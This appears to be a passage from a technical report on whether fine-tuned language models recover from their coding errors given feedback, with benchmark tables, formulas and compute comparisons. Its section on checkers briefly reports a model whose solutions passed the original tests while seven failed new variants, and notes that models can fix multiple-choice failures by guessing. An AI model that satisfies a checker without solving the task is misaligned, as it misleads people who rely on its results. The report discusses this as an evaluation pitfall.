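The RL version's result is also biased upward, because it comes from four selected trials and six of the 26 tasks were in its training data. All the tasks were in C++, the language the models had been fine-tuned to write, so the study shows that first attempts and repairs can change differently on the domain task, but it did not test other abilities.

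### Can a worse starter catch up?

Comparisons between different models show that it can. The table gives Arimbur's results on the 164 problems of HumanEval, in per cent.

| Model | First attempt | After up to four repairs | Gain in points | Failures recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 76.8 | 9.8 | 29.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 90.2 | 17.1 | 63.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6 | 89.6 | 14.0 | 57.5 |
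| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 93.3 | 10.4 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6 | 96.3 | 9.8 | 72.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2 | 93.9 | 6.7 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 | 92.7 | 4.9 | 40.0 |

Models with high first scores tended to gain less, in large part because they had fewer failures to recover. The recovery rate, the share of its failures that a model recovered, is the better measure of repair, and it shows no clear trend with the first score. The model with the lowest first score had the lowest recovery rate, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest despite a high first score. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain is probably inflated, because its reasoning text sometimes kept the scoring program from finding its code on the first attempt.

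On MBPP, a set of 257 short Python problems, Flash started 8 points behind Maverick and finished about a point ahead. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation* (2026) reports a similar result in ABAP, a business programming language. GPT-5 started at 19.3%, below Claude Sonnet 4's 24.1%, but reached the highest final score, 77.1%, after five rounds of compiler feedback.

Kiecker and colleagues likewise found that the gaps between three models were widest before any repair and then narrowed. In a code-translation task, one model started near 30% and another near 85%, and both levelled off at about the same point. But the gap can shrink even when the weaker model doesn't have a higher recovery rate, as the example with equal rates shows. These studies also compare models that differ in many ways, so they can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning on recovery.

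### Repair before and after fine-tuning

No published study appears to have measured both first-attempt and repaired accuracy on a broad general suite before and after domain SFT. The closest evidence is *VisCoder* (Ni, Nie and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct to draw charts in Python. It tested the model on 175 charts in each of three plotting libraries and allowed up to three repair attempts. The table shows the percentage of programs that ran without error on the first attempt and after repair.

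| Training data | Matplotlib | Seaborn | Plotly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 78.3 → 83.4 | 68.6 → 86.3 | 48.0 → 71.4 |
| 105,000 plotting scripts | 66.3 → 72.0 | 55.4 → 69.7 | 49.7 → 61.1 |
| 45,000 correction dialogues | 88.0 → 90.9 | 44.0 → 59.4 | 62.9 → 77.7 |
| Full mix, over 200,000 examples | 87.4 → 91.4 | 76.6 → 90.3 | 74.3 → 81.7 |

After training on plotting scripts alone, the model wrote worse first attempts in two of the libraries, and repair did not make up for it. In Seaborn, its recovery rate was 32%, compared with 56% for the base model, so it fell further behind, from 13.2 points to 16.6. In Plotly, it was 1.7 points ahead of the base model on first attempts but 10.3 points behind after repair.

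The model fine-tuned on the full mix did better than the base model throughout, but repair narrowed its lead in Plotly from 26.3 points to 10.3. The base model could work out from error messages much of what the other model had learned from fine-tuning.

The nearest comparison for tasks outside a single domain is older and concerns general instruction tuning. *MINT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gave models up to five turns to solve 586 problems in reasoning, coding and household planning. Instruction tuning raised CodeLLaMA 34B's success rate from 0.2% to 2.6% with one turn, but lowered it from 28.2% to 17.1% with five. Part of the loss may come from formatting, because the tuned model sometimes wrote output that the test program couldn't read. Instruction tuning raised Lemur 70B's success rate with five turns from 26.3% to 37.0%. The models could also use the turns to run code before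 proposing an answer, so these figures don't measure only how well they corrected failed attempts.

### Why fine-tuning may weaken the second attempt

A model that has become too sure of one answer will tend to give it again. If it ignores the feedback, the chance that two attempts produce the same answer is

$$\sum_y q(y \mid x)^2$$

where $q(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. With three answers at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the chance is 38%. If training sharpens these to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, it rises to about 82%. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, found this problem after reinforcement learning on single attempts. In about 70% of the cases where their model failed five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer every time.

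SFT could have the same effect, because it narrows the range of a model's outputs. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) confirmed this narrowing across several models in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, but they did not test whether it makes repair less successful.

Domain datasets also seldom contain mistakes. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), a study of agents that analyse satellite images, found that training on error-free expert runs left the agents slow to adjust after something went wrong. Training on runs that included failures and recoveries helped more, especially when the loss skipped the mistaken steps so that the agents did not learn to imitate them. In a better-controlled comparison, *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) found that training on recoveries improved the ability of agents that operate computer programs to recover much more than training on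 the same number of tokens from successful runs.

However, training on examples of corrections does not always help a model recover from its errors. In the chart experiment, the model trained on correction dialogues recovered from only 28% of its Seaborn failures, half the base model's rate. A pilot in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) found that a model could learn to predict verified corrections without becoming reliably better at recovering from errors. The pilot used at most 25 held-out questions, most of which the base model already solved.

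Training for later turns can also make a model worse at other tasks. According to *TurnWise* (2026), SFT on invented conversations raised scores on later turns by up to 12.8 points but lowered scores on MMLU and IFEval. Preference training on such conversations raised later-turn scores by up to 9.2 points and left scores on those two tests mostly unchanged.

### A reliable checker

The two-round formula assumes that a checker sends back every wrong answer and no right ones. Without one, the model has to revise everything, and it may spoil a share $b$ of its correct answers:

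$$S = p\,(1-b) + (1-p)\,r$$

With $p$ at 78%, $r$ at 30% and $b$ at 5%, the score after two rounds is 80.7% instead of 84.6%. Second attempts do sometimes make results worse. In *LintEval* (2026), which asks models to tidy up code in response to automatic style warnings, a second round of feedback lowered the share of programs that still worked by 1.2 to 3.8 points. *FindStatBench* (Dan, 2026) gave a Qwen model one chance to repair mathematical programs that had failed any of a few public examples. The repairs improved its results on 385 tasks and worsened them on 274.

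A checker can also accept wrong answers. In *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (2026), a model eventually passed the original tests on all 30 text-matching tasks, but seven of its solutions failed on new variants. In the chart experiment, a program passed if it ran, whether or not the chart was right. Repair raised the smaller fine-tuned model's pass rate in Seaborn from 73.7% to 78.3%, while the average rating of how closely its charts matched the intended ones stayed at 48 out of 100.

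Many of the abilities that domain SFT harms have no such checker. A program can count words to enforce a word limit, but it can't easily tell whether medical advice is sound. Asking the model to check itself is a poor substitute. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026), self-reflection barely improved research reports on average.

Multiple-choice tests have the opposite problem, because the feedback reveals too much about the answer. On a four-option question, a model that is told its answer was wrong can guess among the other three and correct 33% of its failures by luck. On a yes-or-no question, it can correct all of them by switching its answer. Even so, *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that small models gained little, and inconsistently, when told they were wrong and asked to answer again.

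### Computing and equal attempts

Only failures need a second attempt, so the fine-tuned model in the worked example makes 122 attempts per 100 tasks and the base model makes 120. To match the base model's first-pass score of 80%, the fine-tuned model would have to retry about seven of its 22 failures. If a retry uses as much compute as a first attempt, that is a computing tax of about 7% in Jan Leike's terms. A retry will often use more, because its prompt also includes the earlier code and the error.

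Some of the benefit of repair also comes from having more tries. Arimbur compared up to four repairs with five independent attempts, counting a problem as solved if any attempt passed. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better with independent attempts, solving 79.9% of problems against 76.8% with repair. Llama 3.3 70B did better with repair, solving 93.3% against 90.9%, and used less than half as many tokens. The independent attempts were sampled more randomly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the feedback.

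The number of attempts can change a result more than fine-tuning does. In *More with Less* (2026), three models translated scientific code between two programming systems. Their success rates rose from 12.5% or less before any repairs to between 58% and 79% within nine repairs. Kiecker and colleagues found that the first three or four repairs brought most of the gains and recommend that researchers always report the repair limit.

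A fair comparison gives both models the same feedback and number of attempts. If a developer reports 84.6% for the fine-tuned model after two attempts and 80% for the base model after one, fine-tuning appears to have raised the score by 4.6 points. With the same feedback and a second attempt, the base model would score 86%, still 1.4 points ahead.
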